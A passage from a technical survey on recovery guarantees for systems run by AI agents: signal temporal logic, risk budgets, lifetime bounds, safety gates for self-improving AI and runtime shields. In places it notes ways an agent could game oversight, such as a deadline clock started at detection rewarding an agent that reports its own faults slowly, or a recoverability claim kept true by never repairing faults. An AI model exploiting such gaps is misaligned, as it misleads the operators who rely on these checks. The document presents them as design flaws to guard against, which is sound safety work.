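The exponential distribution gives very short repairs a high probability, even when the work has a minimum length. It is also memoryless, so a repair that averages 8 hours still has 8 hours to go on average after 24 hours of work. In the last row, a repair that isn't finished after 2 hours has another 60 hours to go, perhaps because the staff are waiting for a part. An exponential model with the right average would overstate the probability of meeting the 24-hour deadline for that row and understate it for Rebuild.

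The assumption can distort a result even when the model's other figures are correct. Suppose Restore is a race between success at a rate of 0.9 per hour and loss at a rate of 0.01 per hour. The probability of eventual return is still 0.989, and an attempt to repair the server still ends, in success or loss, after 1.1 hours on average. But the probability of return within two hours falls from 0.981 to 0.829.

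Modellers can get around this by splitting a repair into stages, as in the second row of the table, or by adding separate branches for easy and difficult faults. Both methods add states to the model and require records of how long individual repairs took, because the average repair time doesn't determine the shape of the distribution.

### Measuring how well a signal meets a requirement

So far the server has been either Normal or not, but an operator usually has a measurement, such as the response time in milliseconds, and a threshold for it. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) expresses requirements on measurements that vary over time. Its basic statements compare a measurement with a number, as in "response time ≤ 200". STL combines these statements with "not", "and" and "until", and attaches a time interval to each "until", F or G.

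STL also gives each requirement a number, called its *robustness value*, which is positive if the signal meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. For a basic statement, the value is the margin between the measurement and the threshold. For "and" it is the smaller of the two values, for F the largest value in the interval, and for G the smallest. Suppose the response times at hours 0 to 4 after a fault are 900, 600, 350, 180 and 150 milliseconds, and the threshold is 200. The margins are −700, −400, −150, 20 and 50. The requirement F[0,4] (response time ≤ 200) has robustness 50, the largest of these margins. With a two-hour deadline, only the first three margins count, and the robustness is −150.

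Disturbances can build up, so a system with a robustness of 50 can't necessarily withstand disturbances of 50 milliseconds. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems* (Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani, 2024) defines a system's resilience as the largest disturbance it can suffer at every step and still meet its requirement. For example, a server might start with 800 delayed requests, clear half of its backlog each hour, and need to have at most 200 left after three hours. Undisturbed, it has 100 left, so its robustness is 100. If up to d extra requests arrive each hour, it can have as many as 100 + 1.75d left, so it can tolerate only about 57 an hour. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) studies resilience in systems that evolve continuously.

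### Recovering and staying recovered

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use "resilience" for something closer to recovery. (The lead author is not the Chen who worked on rPATL.) For a requirement φ, such as a response time of at most 200 milliseconds, they write

R(α, β) = ¬φ U[0,α] G[0,β) φ.

The signal may violate φ for up to α, and must then satisfy it continuously for at least β. The second condition is called *durability*.

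A more obvious formula is F[0,α] G[0,β) φ, often called stabilisation, which requires a safe stretch of length β to start by time α. It differs from R when the first recovery doesn't last. Suppose the server comes back after one hour, breaks again an hour later, comes back at hour three and then runs for a week. With α = 4 hours and β = 24 hours, it satisfies stabilisation because of the second recovery, but it fails R because the first recovery lasted only an hour. Chen and colleagues chose the first recovery so that it is clear which one to score.

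The score is a pair of numbers. The first is how long before α the signal recovered, and the second is how much longer than β it then stayed safe. A negative number means a missed bound. For example, (2, 5) means the signal recovered 2 time units early and stayed safe 5 units longer than required. A score of (3, 3) has better recovery but worse durability, so neither pair is better overall, and Chen and colleagues keep both. But they rank a pair that meets both bounds above a pair that misses one, so (1, 1) ranks above (−2, 3).

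The paper proposes G R(α, β) for requirements on every recovery in an interval. This formula is stricter than it looks because G also applies to the last good moment before a new fault, when the signal is about to break and so can't satisfy β. In one of the paper's examples, with α = 1 and β = 2, one of the worst scores is (1, −1), from a moment when the signal was still good. A specification meant to allow several outages should apply R only at the moments when an outage begins.

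Their first case study is a simulated drone that delivers packages to two rooftops in a 130-second flight, with α and β both set to 4 seconds. While climbing in an unsteady spiral, it repeatedly comes within 1.5 metres of a building. When φ is "keep the distance for the whole flight", the score is (−73.3, 48.7), because φ becomes true only after the last violation, 77.3 seconds into the flight. When φ is "keep the distance at this moment", checked throughout the flight, the worst recovery scores (−0.25, 5.8), a quarter of a second late. The same flight therefore looks hopeless or nearly acceptable depending on where G appears in the formula.

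The drone never exceeded its height limit of 120 metres, yet the moment-by-moment formula scores that requirement (4, −4). The durability is negative because of the last instant of the recording, when no time remained to stay safe for 4 seconds. Anyone auditing such scores should check whether a poor durability reflects a failure or just the end of the data.

The second study simulates a flock of 30 birds for 500 seconds, with random displacements applied to 20 of them during three 50-second periods. With α and β both at 30 seconds, one of the worst recoveries scores (−42.7, 17.2), meaning the flock took 72.7 seconds to reunite and stayed together for 47.2. Chen and colleagues conclude that the flock is resilient, which seems too generous because this recovery took more than twice the time allowed. The flock also split up again just as the next period of displacements began, so its durability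 depended on the timing of the disturbances as well as on how well it had recovered.

### A controller that trades speed against durability

Recovering quickly and staying recovered can conflict. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Paoletti and colleagues, 2022) presents a controller called ResilienC. At each time step, it finds every plan that can't be improved on one goal without doing worse on the other, picks one by a preset rule, carries out its first action and then plans again. The method requires a system whose next state is a linear function of its present state and the control action.

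In a test with a simulated car that had left its lane, α was 1.8 seconds and β was 2.5 seconds. The controller found three plans:

| Plan | Back in lane after | Then stays for | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2.0 s | 4.0 s | (−0.2, 1.5) |
| Intermediate | 1.7 s | 0.3 s | (0.1, −2.2) |
| Aggressive | 1.6 s | 0.2 s | (0.2, −2.3) |

The aggressive plan returns the car to its lane first but overshoots and leaves the lane again almost at once. No plan meets both bounds, and the scores don't show which failure is worse. Most people would choose the cautious plan, even though it is 0.2 seconds late. Ranking the plans by recovery speed alone would put the aggressive one first.

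The other test had two delivery robots that needed to keep their batteries charged. With a plan in which both recharged, they took 29 time steps to recover and then met the requirement for 24. With a plan in which one skipped charging, they recovered in 16 steps but then met the requirement for only 15. Each decision took 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 78 milliseconds for the car, so the method may be too slow for complicated requirements. Chen and colleagues suggest training a neural network to imitate the controller. *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (2025) applies the same pair of scores to wireless networks.

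### Requirements on random signals

An STL formula is true or false of a single signal, but a stochastic world model produces many possible signals. The simplest way to apply STL to such a model is to bound the probability that the formula is true. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) studies these probabilities, including how they respond to small changes in the process. It also defines a formula's horizon, which is how far into the future someone has to look to evaluate it. The horizon of R(α, β) is α + β, so with a 24-hour deadline and a week of durability, an operator may have to wait eight days to find out whether a recovery satisfied the formula.

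Another approach applies a risk measure to the score. *STL-Based Motion Planning and Uncertainty-Aware Risk Analysis for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses the mean, a quantile and the tail mean for drones that work alongside people, and treats a negative tail mean as a sign of unsafe behaviour. For the server, let the score be the number of hours left when it returns, under always Rebuild and a 24-hour deadline. The mean score is 16 hours, and 95% of recoveries finish with at least 4 hours to spare. But the worst 5% take 25 hours on average, so their mean score is −1. The server therefore meets the requirement to recover by the deadline with probability at least 0.95, but not the requirement that the mean score of the worst 5% be at least 0.

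Risk can also go inside the basic statements, as in *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (2026). Instead of "response time ≤ 200", the specification requires some risk measure of the response time to be at most 200. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, each statement becomes an ordinary function of the mean and spread, and a planner can combine the statements as in plain STL. This makes planning easier, but it limits the risk at each moment separately. If the server is fast enough with probability 0.99 at each of 24 hourly checks, the probability that it passes all 24 could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.99, depending on how often several checks fail on the same day.

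Engineers often have recorded trajectories instead of a distribution. *pacSTL* (2025) uses such data to compute sets that contain the system's future states with a stated confidence, and evaluates the formula over those sets. Related methods for signals known only to lie within intervals give a third verdict, "undefined", when part of the range satisfies the formula and part doesn't. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) checks running systems whose behaviour may differ somewhat from the collected data.

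### When the clock starts

Suppose monitoring takes five hours to detect that the server is Degraded, and the staff take another four to decide to rebuild it. The probability of meeting a 24-hour deadline then depends on which event starts the clock:

| Clock starts at | Time left for repairs | Probability of meeting the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| the fault | 15 hours | 0.875 |
| its detection | 20 hours | 0.969 |
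| the decision to rebuild | 24 hours | 0.984 |

With a threshold of 0.95, only the first of these fails. Users experience the delay from the moment the fault occurs, so a bound meant to protect them should usually start then. Starting the clock at detection rewards slow detection, which matters especially when the AI agent that caused the fault must also report it. However, nobody may know when an unnoticed fault began. The model can handle this with a separate state for "Degraded but not yet detected", but its author then has to estimate how long the server stays in that state.

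A deadline can also restart by accident. The formula P≥0.95 [F≤24h safe] is true in Degraded under always Rebuild, and it is still true after five failed attempts, because the state doesn't record how much time has passed. A monitor that evaluates it every four hours could report on the fourth day of an outage that the server will probably be back within 24 hours. After five failures, the probability of meeting the original deadline is only 0.5, since there is time for one more attempt. Checking the original deadline requires a state that includes the hours already used.

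### How long the recovery should last

A long durability requirement rules out repairs that only hide the fault, but a sound repair can also fail it if a new fault occurs. Suppose the AI agent goes back to making one change an hour as soon as the server is Normal. Under always Rebuild, the server returns within 24 hours and then stays Normal for another 24 with probability 0.984 × 0.99²⁴, or about 0.77. If the bound is 0.95, the longest durability requirement this policy can meet is three hours. The operator could have the agent pause after each repair, or could require durability only against a recurrence of the same fault, which needs a model that distinguishes old faults from new ones. A sensible minimum durability is the time that staff need to confirm the repair and take a fresh backup, because they would not have one if a second fault occurred sooner.

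### How a deadline can favour the riskier repair

Suppose the staff can use both repairs and want the highest probability of meeting the 24-hour deadline. The best policy is to try Rebuild up to five times and, if the server is still Degraded after 20 hours, to spend the last four hours on Restore. Trying Restore up to four times would succeed with probability 0.989, compared with 0.5 for one more Rebuild. This policy meets the deadline with probability 0.9997, compared with 0.984 for always using Rebuild.

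In exchange, a server that reaches the twentieth hour now has a 1.1% chance of being permanently destroyed, whereas more Rebuilds would have brought it back for certain. The policy takes this risk because, under the deadline formula, returning an hour late counts the same as never returning.

Adding a second requirement removes the incentive. If a single policy has to satisfy both P≥0.95 [F≤24h safe] and P≥1 [F safe], the staff can't use Restore, but they can meet both requirements by always choosing Rebuild. With a two-hour deadline, no policy can meet both, because only Restore is fast enough. An operator who insists on two hours therefore accepts about a 1.1% chance of losing the server in each incident, and this risk adds up over many incidents. The alternative is to make Restore harmless, for instance by keeping a second copy of the backup on another machine and a spare server to load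 it on.

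## Turning a lifetime bound into per-action limits

An operator who uses Restore after a fault accepts a 1.1% chance of losing the server permanently. An AI agent that makes 100 changes a day will degrade the server about once a day, so a risk that may be tolerable for one incident recurs almost daily. If the staff always use Restore, each change has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 / 0.91, or about 0.00011, of leading to permanent loss.

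| Changes made | Probability that the server is Lost |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 67% |
| 36,500 (one year) | 98% |

Yet the chance of return is at least 0.98 in every state except Lost. It is 0.989 in Degraded and 1 in Normal. These figures are consistent with the table because F safe covers only the next return.

The risk of missing a deadline accumulates in the same way. Always Restore meets a two-hour deadline with probability 0.981, so it meets the deadline in ten incidents in a row with probability 0.981¹⁰, or 83%, and in a hundred with probability 15%. An operator may be content to limit how often late returns happen, since the server is still there afterwards. A permanent loss happens only once, so it needs a *lifetime bound*, which limits the probability of entering a lost state at any time during operation.

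### Why "always 98% recoverable" is either certain or false

If a Markov chain's probability of eventual return is at least 0.98 in every state it can reach, then it returns almost surely. A vendor's claim that a Markov chain is always at least 98% recoverable in this sense is therefore either false or equivalent to a claim of almost-sure return.

The proof uses Lévy's zero-one law, which describes how the probability of an event changes as it is updated on everything observed so far in a random process. With probability one, the updated probability tends to 1 if the event happens at some point, and to 0 if it never does.

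Let p > 0 be the claimed threshold for the probability of returning to the safe set. In a Markov chain, the probability of return given the history so far depends only on the present state, so it stays at least p until the system returns. By Lévy's zero-one law, this probability tends to 0 on almost every path that never returns. The system therefore returns with probability one.

The size of p does not affect the probability of return, so a Markov chain that is always at least 1% recoverable is as certain to return as one that is always at least 98% recoverable.

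The server under always Restore fails the vendor's claim because it can reach Lost. Abdulla, Ben Henda and Mayr (2007) prove in *Decisive Markov Chains* that if the chance of return is at least some fixed α > 0 wherever return is possible, the system almost surely reaches either the safe set or a state with no way back. It therefore almost surely either keeps returning forever or ends up in a state with no way back. If the agent never stops making changes, the server ends up Lost with probability one, because it can get there from both Normal and Degraded.

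The fixed threshold matters in infinite models. For the support team whose backlog is more likely to grow than to shrink, the chance of ever clearing a backlog of n tickets is (2/3)ⁿ. This is positive for every n but falls below any fixed positive threshold as the backlog grows, so the result doesn't apply. In a finite model where return is always possible, the smallest chance of return from any state serves as the threshold.

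A claim about every state is more informative with a deadline. *Quantitative Reachability Properties Beyond Decisiveness* (2026) uses such a condition, which it calls bounded coarseness. Wherever return is possible, the system must return within ℓ steps with probability at least δ. Always Rebuild meets this condition with ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.5.

An author can also allow a small chance that the claim fails, as in the formula P≥0.999 [G P≥0.95 [F safe]]. In any history where the chance of return never falls below 0.95, the system almost surely returns to the safe set after every fault. The formula therefore implies a lifetime bound of at least 0.999 on the probability that the system never gets stuck outside the safe set.

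### Keeping recovery possible by never trying it

The zero-one result requires the chance of return to be calculated under the policy the system actually follows. In an MDP, "recoverable" often means that some recovery policy would work, whether or not the system uses it.

Suppose Restore is the only repair, and the AI agent keeps working slowly with the server Degraded forever. At every moment, staff would have a 0.989 probability of recovering the server if they began using Restore. The claim "always at least 98% recoverable" therefore stays true forever, even though recovery is not certain and never happens. Once staff try Restore, they will eventually either recover the server or lose it, and the probability of recovery becomes 1 or 0.

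Such a guarantee still limits the risk of a single recall. If an agent only ever enters states that are at least 98% recoverable, an operator who recalls it once faces at most a 2% risk of failure, however long it has been running. But if the operator sends the agent back to work after each recovery, every recovery can carry a new 2% risk. The bound therefore has to specify how many recoveries it covers, and it should include a deadline so that an agent can't satisfy it by leaving every fault unrepaired.

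### Dividing a lifetime bound over a year

Suppose the operator wants the probability of losing the server during a year's 36,500 changes to be at most 1%. If every change has the same independent risk r of leading to a loss, then (1 − r)³⁶⁵⁰⁰ must be at least 0.99, so

r ≤ 1 − 0.99^(1/36,500) ≈ 2.75 × 10⁻⁷.

Dividing 1% by 36,500 gives 2.74 × 10⁻⁷. This slightly stricter limit keeps the total risk within 1% even when the risks are not independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound).

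Always Restore exceeds the limit about 400 times over. To meet it, the operator would need a Restore procedure that loses the server in no more than about one incident in 36,000. The alternative is to use Rebuild, which has no risk of loss in this model. (A real reinstallation could fail in ways that the model leaves out.)

The shares don't have to be equal. A single attempt at Restore has a 1% chance of destroying the server, so a *risk budget* of 1% covers one attempt a year if the staff use Rebuild the rest of the time. They would do best to save it for an outage where a two-hour deadline matters. A successful attempt still uses up the budget. If the staff got the 1% back every time Restore worked, they could keep using Restore until it destroyed the server. A monitor that checks each action before it runs can track how much of the budget has been used.

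### Operation with no end date

Dividing by the number of actions doesn't work for a system with no planned end. Number the actions 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let rₜ be the probability that action t causes a loss, given that no earlier action has. The system survives them all with probability

(1 − r₀)(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…,

which is at most e^−(r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …), because 1 − x ≤ e^(−x). If the sum of the risks is infinite, this probability is zero and loss is certain. For the chance of loss to stay below ε, the sum can be at most −ln(1 − ε), or 0.01005 for ε = 1%. By the union bound, a sum of at most ε is always enough. For a small ε, a lifetime bound is therefore almost exactly a budget of ε that every future action has to share.

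A constant risk has an infinite sum, however small it is. So does a risk that falls in proportion to 1/t, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, so the schedule

rₜ = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²)

adds up to exactly ε. With ε = 1%, the first action may carry a risk of 0.6%, but the thousandth may carry only about 6 × 10⁻⁹. The first ten actions use up 94% of the budget. An operator can get a more useful division by applying the same rule to years and splitting each year's share equally among its 36,500 changes.

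| How the 1% is divided | 1st change | 1,000th | 36,500th | 1,000,000th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for one year, then stop | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |
| Schedule applied to each change | 6.1 × 10⁻³ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁻¹² | 6.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Schedule applied to each year | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The yearly version's first-year allowance is about 40% smaller than that of a schedule that stops after a year. By the millionth change, in year 28, the allowed risk per change is about one in five billion. No schedule avoids this decline, because allowances that stay above a fixed positive level add up to infinity.

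### AI systems that test their own changes

The same arithmetic applies to self-modifying AI systems. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are hard to find for complex learning systems, so *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with statistical tests.

The system fixes each candidate change before comparing it with the current version on fresh data. Test number k has an error allowance αₖ, which limits the probability of accepting a candidate that is no better than the current version. If the allowances add up to at most δ, the union bound limits the probability of ever accepting such a candidate to δ, even though each candidate depends on the results of earlier tests. Failed tests also use up their allowance. Wu and colleagues originally used allowances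 of 6δ/(π²k²), the schedule above. Another choice is δ/[k(k + 1)], whose terms fall slightly more slowly in the long run.

The shrinking allowances make it harder to accept good changes. In one calculation, a candidate improved the score by 0.10 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, and each test could use up to 512 observations. A test with a fixed 5% allowance accepted the candidate 29% of the time. Under a lifetime budget of 5%, the acceptance rate fell to 4.6% at the tenth test and 1.0% at the fortieth. Even the best possible test would have accepted it only 4.0% of the time at the fortieth.

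Wu and colleagues also simulated runs of 40 rounds in which the largest possible gain was 0.10. With the lifetime budget, a run accepted 0.32 useful changes on average, compared with 1.30 when every test had a 5% allowance. The budget also reduced the share of runs that accepted at least one change that brought no improvement, from about 4% to 0.15%. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were changes with no effect, so in these simulations the budget blocked most of the improvement while preventing very little harm.

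The guarantee also covers only the measured score, and Wu and colleagues point out that it does not limit rare catastrophic losses. For a recoverability bound, the test would have to detect a small increase in the probability of permanent loss, which is much harder to measure than an average score because most test runs contain no losses.

The decline is much slower if later tests can use more data. By a formula in the paper, about 2,400 observations are enough to accept a gain of 0.10 with 90% probability at the first test. At the thousandth test, the allowance αₖ is 500,000 times smaller, but about 6,300 observations are enough because the data needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/αₖ.

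Repeating a check has a similar effect. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) proves that if a randomised check is wrong at most a third of the time, the majority verdict of N independent runs is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18). Reducing the error to the schedule's allowance takes 93 runs for the first change and 341 for the thousandth. The runs have to be independent. An AI model with a blind spot can make the same mistake every time it judges the same change.

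*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and code while the underlying model stays fixed. It concludes that the costs of verification and evaluation determine how far such an agent can reliably improve.

### Bounded risk and unlimited improvement

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate that screens an AI system's changes to itself can keep total risk finite while accepting an unlimited number of safe changes. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth change if it is unsafe, and let TPRₙ (the true positive rate) be the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. The two requirements are then that Σδₙ is finite and ΣTPRₙ is infinite.

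Scrivens proves that a gate can't meet both requirements under certain conditions. The gate has to be a classifier, which judges each change by measured features, and safe and unsafe changes must overlap in those features. Then

TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β,

where C and β < 1 depend on the overlap. If δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p > 1, and the overlap satisfies a technical condition, the TPRₙ also have a finite sum. The expected number of safe changes accepted is then finite, so the system eventually stops improving.

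Suppose, for example, that the feature is normally distributed for both safe and unsafe changes, with means one standard deviation apart, and that the δₙ may add up to 1. It is best to split this budget evenly. Over 100 changes, each δₙ is 0.01 and the best classifier accepts about 9% of safe changes, or at most about 9. Over a million changes, each δₙ is one in a million and the best classifier accepts at most about 87 safe changes. A gate that accepted only changes proved safe, with proofs for half of them, would accept 500,000 of the million.

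Scrivens lists several limits to the result. The proof doesn't cover schedules that fall more slowly than 1/n^p for every p > 1, such as 1/(n ln² n), and the best classifier may meet both requirements under those schedules. The result also doesn't apply if the features completely separate safe changes from unsafe ones, and it may not apply if the parameters take only discrete values. A classifier may be good enough for a deployment of 100 changes or fewer with a generous budget.

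A finite sum of risks does not by itself make the lifetime risk small. If an agent proposed a million changes, all unsafe, and their δₙ added up to 1, the gate would let at least one through with probability 63%. But δₙ applies only to unsafe changes, so an agent that proposes fewer of them lowers the total risk even if the gate is no better.

The theorem also assumes that the gate doesn't get more evidence about later changes than about earlier ones. Scrivens extends it to conditions that vary over time, but only if the difference between the safe and unsafe distributions stays within a fixed limit. Wu and colleagues prove that if the evidence in each test is limited in a similar way, the system almost surely accepts only finitely many changes. Neither result covers a gate that gathers more evidence for each successive change, so whether improvement can continue depends largely on the resources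 needed to gather that evidence.

In the proof-based gate that Scrivens proposes, an engineer verifies that a controller keeps a robot at least a distance m from every obstacle in a fixed list of scenarios. The engineer also finds a number L, called a Lipschitz constant, such that changing the controller's parameters by a distance d moves the robot's path by at most L × d. Any change smaller than m / L is then safe in those scenarios, so the gate only has to measure the size of the change.

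Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, compared this gate with 18 classifiers on a small simulated robot controller. All the classifiers failed. Some kept accepting unsafe changes, and one that was retrained during the run rejected everything after step 42. The proof-based gate accepted all 500 changes, and none were unsafe. But those changes were about thirty times smaller than the ones in the classifier tests, and at the larger size the gate would accept fewer than one in a million. For the small controllers, Scrivens calculated L by a method that guarantees the bound. For a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, L was only an estimate, so the claim of zero risk depends on that estimate.

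### Agents that explore

Accumulated risk also affects an agent that learns by trying things out. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in any environment that a computer could simulate. "Best possible" means the best achievable from the agent's current position, so an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal.

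They prove that, with probability one, such an agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it no longer has any real opportunity to cause its own destruction. The proof assumes that the environment does not offer nearly maximal rewards forever.

The agent must try every computable course of action infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If it stopped trying one, it would fall short of optimal in a possible environment where one more attempt brings maximal rewards forever. But if some course of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time the agent tries it in such a situation, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows.

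Cohen and colleagues criticise the common assumption in reinforcement learning that an agent can always get from any state to any other. Under that assumption, every mistake is reversible, so methods built on it may fail badly in environments where some are permanent.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee of near-optimal performance in every conceivable environment. Cohen and colleagues note that AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward, may at some point reasonably decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. They also propose Mentee, an agent that explores only by letting a mentor, such as a human expert, choose the action. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over. Its prior beliefs leave only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of handing over tends to zero, and its performance eventually at least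 matches the mentor's. However, Mentee's exploration is only as safe as the mentor, and an exact version would have to consider every computable environment, so in practice people can run only approximations.

### Does the budget have to last for ever?

No server runs forever, and if the number of changes is fixed, the lifetime risk limit can be divided equally among them. But operators also renew and copy deployments, which adds risk. An operator who allows a 1% risk each year for twenty years has an 18% chance of losing the server. A company with 1,000 such servers should expect to lose ten a year. If the company wants a 1% limit for the whole fleet, the allowance per change falls from 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Anyone setting a lifetime bound should therefore specify how many copies it covers and for how long.

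Wu and colleagues warn that restarting a risk budget does not preserve the original lifetime guarantee. If a review board grants a new 1% budget each January, for example, the risks from different years add up. The board can reasonably accept another year's risk, but it should treat this as a new decision. A year without a loss is weak evidence that the risk is low, because even a server with a 50% annual chance of loss gets through a year without one half the time.

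Standards can also fall if the board compares each version only with the one before. Wu and colleagues credit Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) with studying this problem, called bio-creep, in updates to medical software. If each update may be up to one percentage point less accurate than its predecessor, twenty approved updates could reduce accuracy by twenty points. A board can prevent this by comparing every version with a fixed baseline.

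Re-approval works best when each review checks safety from scratch. Scrivens tested this with a proof-based gate that moved along with the controller. After each batch of small changes, a full check verified the new controller and set a new limit on the size of changes. In a simulated robot arm, ten rounds moved the controller about 17 times further than the first limit allowed, and the gate accepted no unsafe changes. With obstacles added, the gate accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks in one of five runs. In a typical run with obstacles, the safety margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001, leaving less and less room for further changes.

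A more promising reply is that risk falls as the operator learns, most clearly when the uncertainty is about a fixed fact. If there is a 1% chance that a new command always destroys the server, and otherwise it never does, the first use carries a 1% risk. If the server survives, later uses carry none, so the total risk is 1% however often the agent runs the command.

Safe uses lower a command's estimated risk, but not always fast enough to meet a lifetime bound. Suppose an operator considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely for a command's probability of destroying the server. After n safe uses, the estimated risk of the next one is 1/(n + 2). The sum of these estimates over unlimited uses is infinite, and the chance that the server survives N uses is only 1/(N + 1). In general, if the agent repeats a command indefinitely, the chance that the server survives is the operator's initial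 probability that the command's risk is exactly zero. To keep a 1% lifetime bound under indefinite use, the operator must begin at least 99% sure that the command is completely safe.

The operator can do better by learning where mistakes are harmless. The staff can test a new command on a copy of the server, and this uses none of the risk budget if the test can't damage the original. The test can reveal only faults that the copy shares with the real server, so the risk from any remaining difference between them still counts against the budget.

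## Enforcing the bound while the system runs

A limit on the risk of each action has no effect unless something checks the actions before they run. A *shield* is a component that does this and replaces any action that would break the bound. It works with two policies. The task policy, in our case the AI agent, proposes actions that get the work done. The backup policy only tries to keep the system out of lost states or bring it back to the safe set. At each step:

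1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The shield works out the probability of ever entering a lost state if the system takes this action once and the backup policy makes every later decision.
3. If that probability is below the current limit, the action runs. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action for this step.
4. The task policy proposes the next action, and the check starts again.

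The shield can hand control to the backup policy after any step, so it doesn't need to predict what the agent will do later. It can therefore work with an agent whose behaviour nobody understands.

The risk of an action depends on the backup policy as well as on the action itself. Suppose the server's backup policy does nothing in Normal and always uses Rebuild in Degraded. A change by the agent then carries no risk of losing the server, while a single Restore carries a 1% risk. With a limit of 0.5%, the shield allows all the agent's changes but replaces every Restore with a Rebuild. If the backup policy always uses Restore in Degraded instead, the risk of a change rises to 0.01 × 0.011, or about 0.011%.

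The arrangement is older than its use in machine learning. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, name as a forerunner the 1998 Simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over from a more complex one. The original thesis of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme also included a backup policy. Recovery RL (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) trained a task policy and a recovery policy side by side and used a learned estimate of risk to decide when to switch. It had no proof that violations would stay under a given limit. Goodall and Belardinelli add that its estimate covers the two policies acting together, so the agent's unsafe behaviour can make harmless actions look dangerous and cause needless interventions.

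### A shield that forgets

The simplest check applies the same limit at every step. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot et al., 2026) uses a shield that looks h steps ahead. It allows an action if some policy could then keep the system out of unsafe states for those h steps with probability at least 1 − θ. In most of the experiments, θ is 0.05 and h is 100. The shield is memoryless, so its decisions depend only on the current state and not on the risk the agent has already taken.

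On the server, this shield allows Restore after every fault, because one Restore followed by Rebuilds has a 1% chance of losing the server. An agent that makes 100 changes a day and always chooses Restore has a 98% chance of losing the server within a year, even though every action passes the check.

Brorholt and colleagues' shield is also adaptive. It starts with the possible transitions but not their probabilities. The agent's experience gradually supplies a range for each probability, which makes the model an interval MDP. Every 1,000 episodes, the program recomputes the shield, assuming the worst probabilities within the ranges. The researchers trained agents in five small simulated environments, repeated each run 100 times, and calculated how often the final policy would have an unsafe episode.

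The lookahead mattered a great deal in two environments. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one where it may slip into an unsafe state. Both roads are 100 steps long. In "gravity", the agent must collect rewards near a gravity well without crashing into it.

| Steps of lookahead | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
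|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

A shield with a 75-step lookahead let the agent take the 100-step road. A longer lookahead prevented this, but in the gravity environment it also removed most of the reward.

### Making the remaining risk part of the state

A shield can account for past risk by storing how much of the allowed risk remains. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) attaches to each state a number q, the probability of violation that the agent may still incur. When the agent chooses an action, it also chooses a new q for each possible next state. The average of the new values, weighted by the probability of each state, can't exceed the current q. Each new q must also be at least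 that state's minimum risk, which is the risk under the best possible backup policy and equals 1 for a lost state.

Suppose the server is Degraded and q is 2%. Restore leads to Lost with probability 0.01, which uses up one percentage point. The agent can divide the other point between Normal and Degraded. If both get the same value, that value is 0.01 / 0.99, or 1.01%. The agent could also give Normal zero and keep the whole amount for further attempts at Restore. If q had been 1% at the start, both would get zero, and the shield would allow only Rebuild from then on.

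Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the agent starts with q = p, its total probability of violation is at most p. They also prove that when the minimum risks are exact, the best policy under these rules earns as much reward as the best policy that meets the bound. The minimum risks must never be underestimated. Ordinary value iteration approaches them from below, so they use a version that also computes an upper limit.

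In tests on models with 81 to about 100,000 states, agents stayed within the bound both during and after training. But the method requires known transition probabilities, and the agent has to choose an extra number for every possible next state. Agents also learned more slowly with a shield than without one, and much more slowly in some environments.

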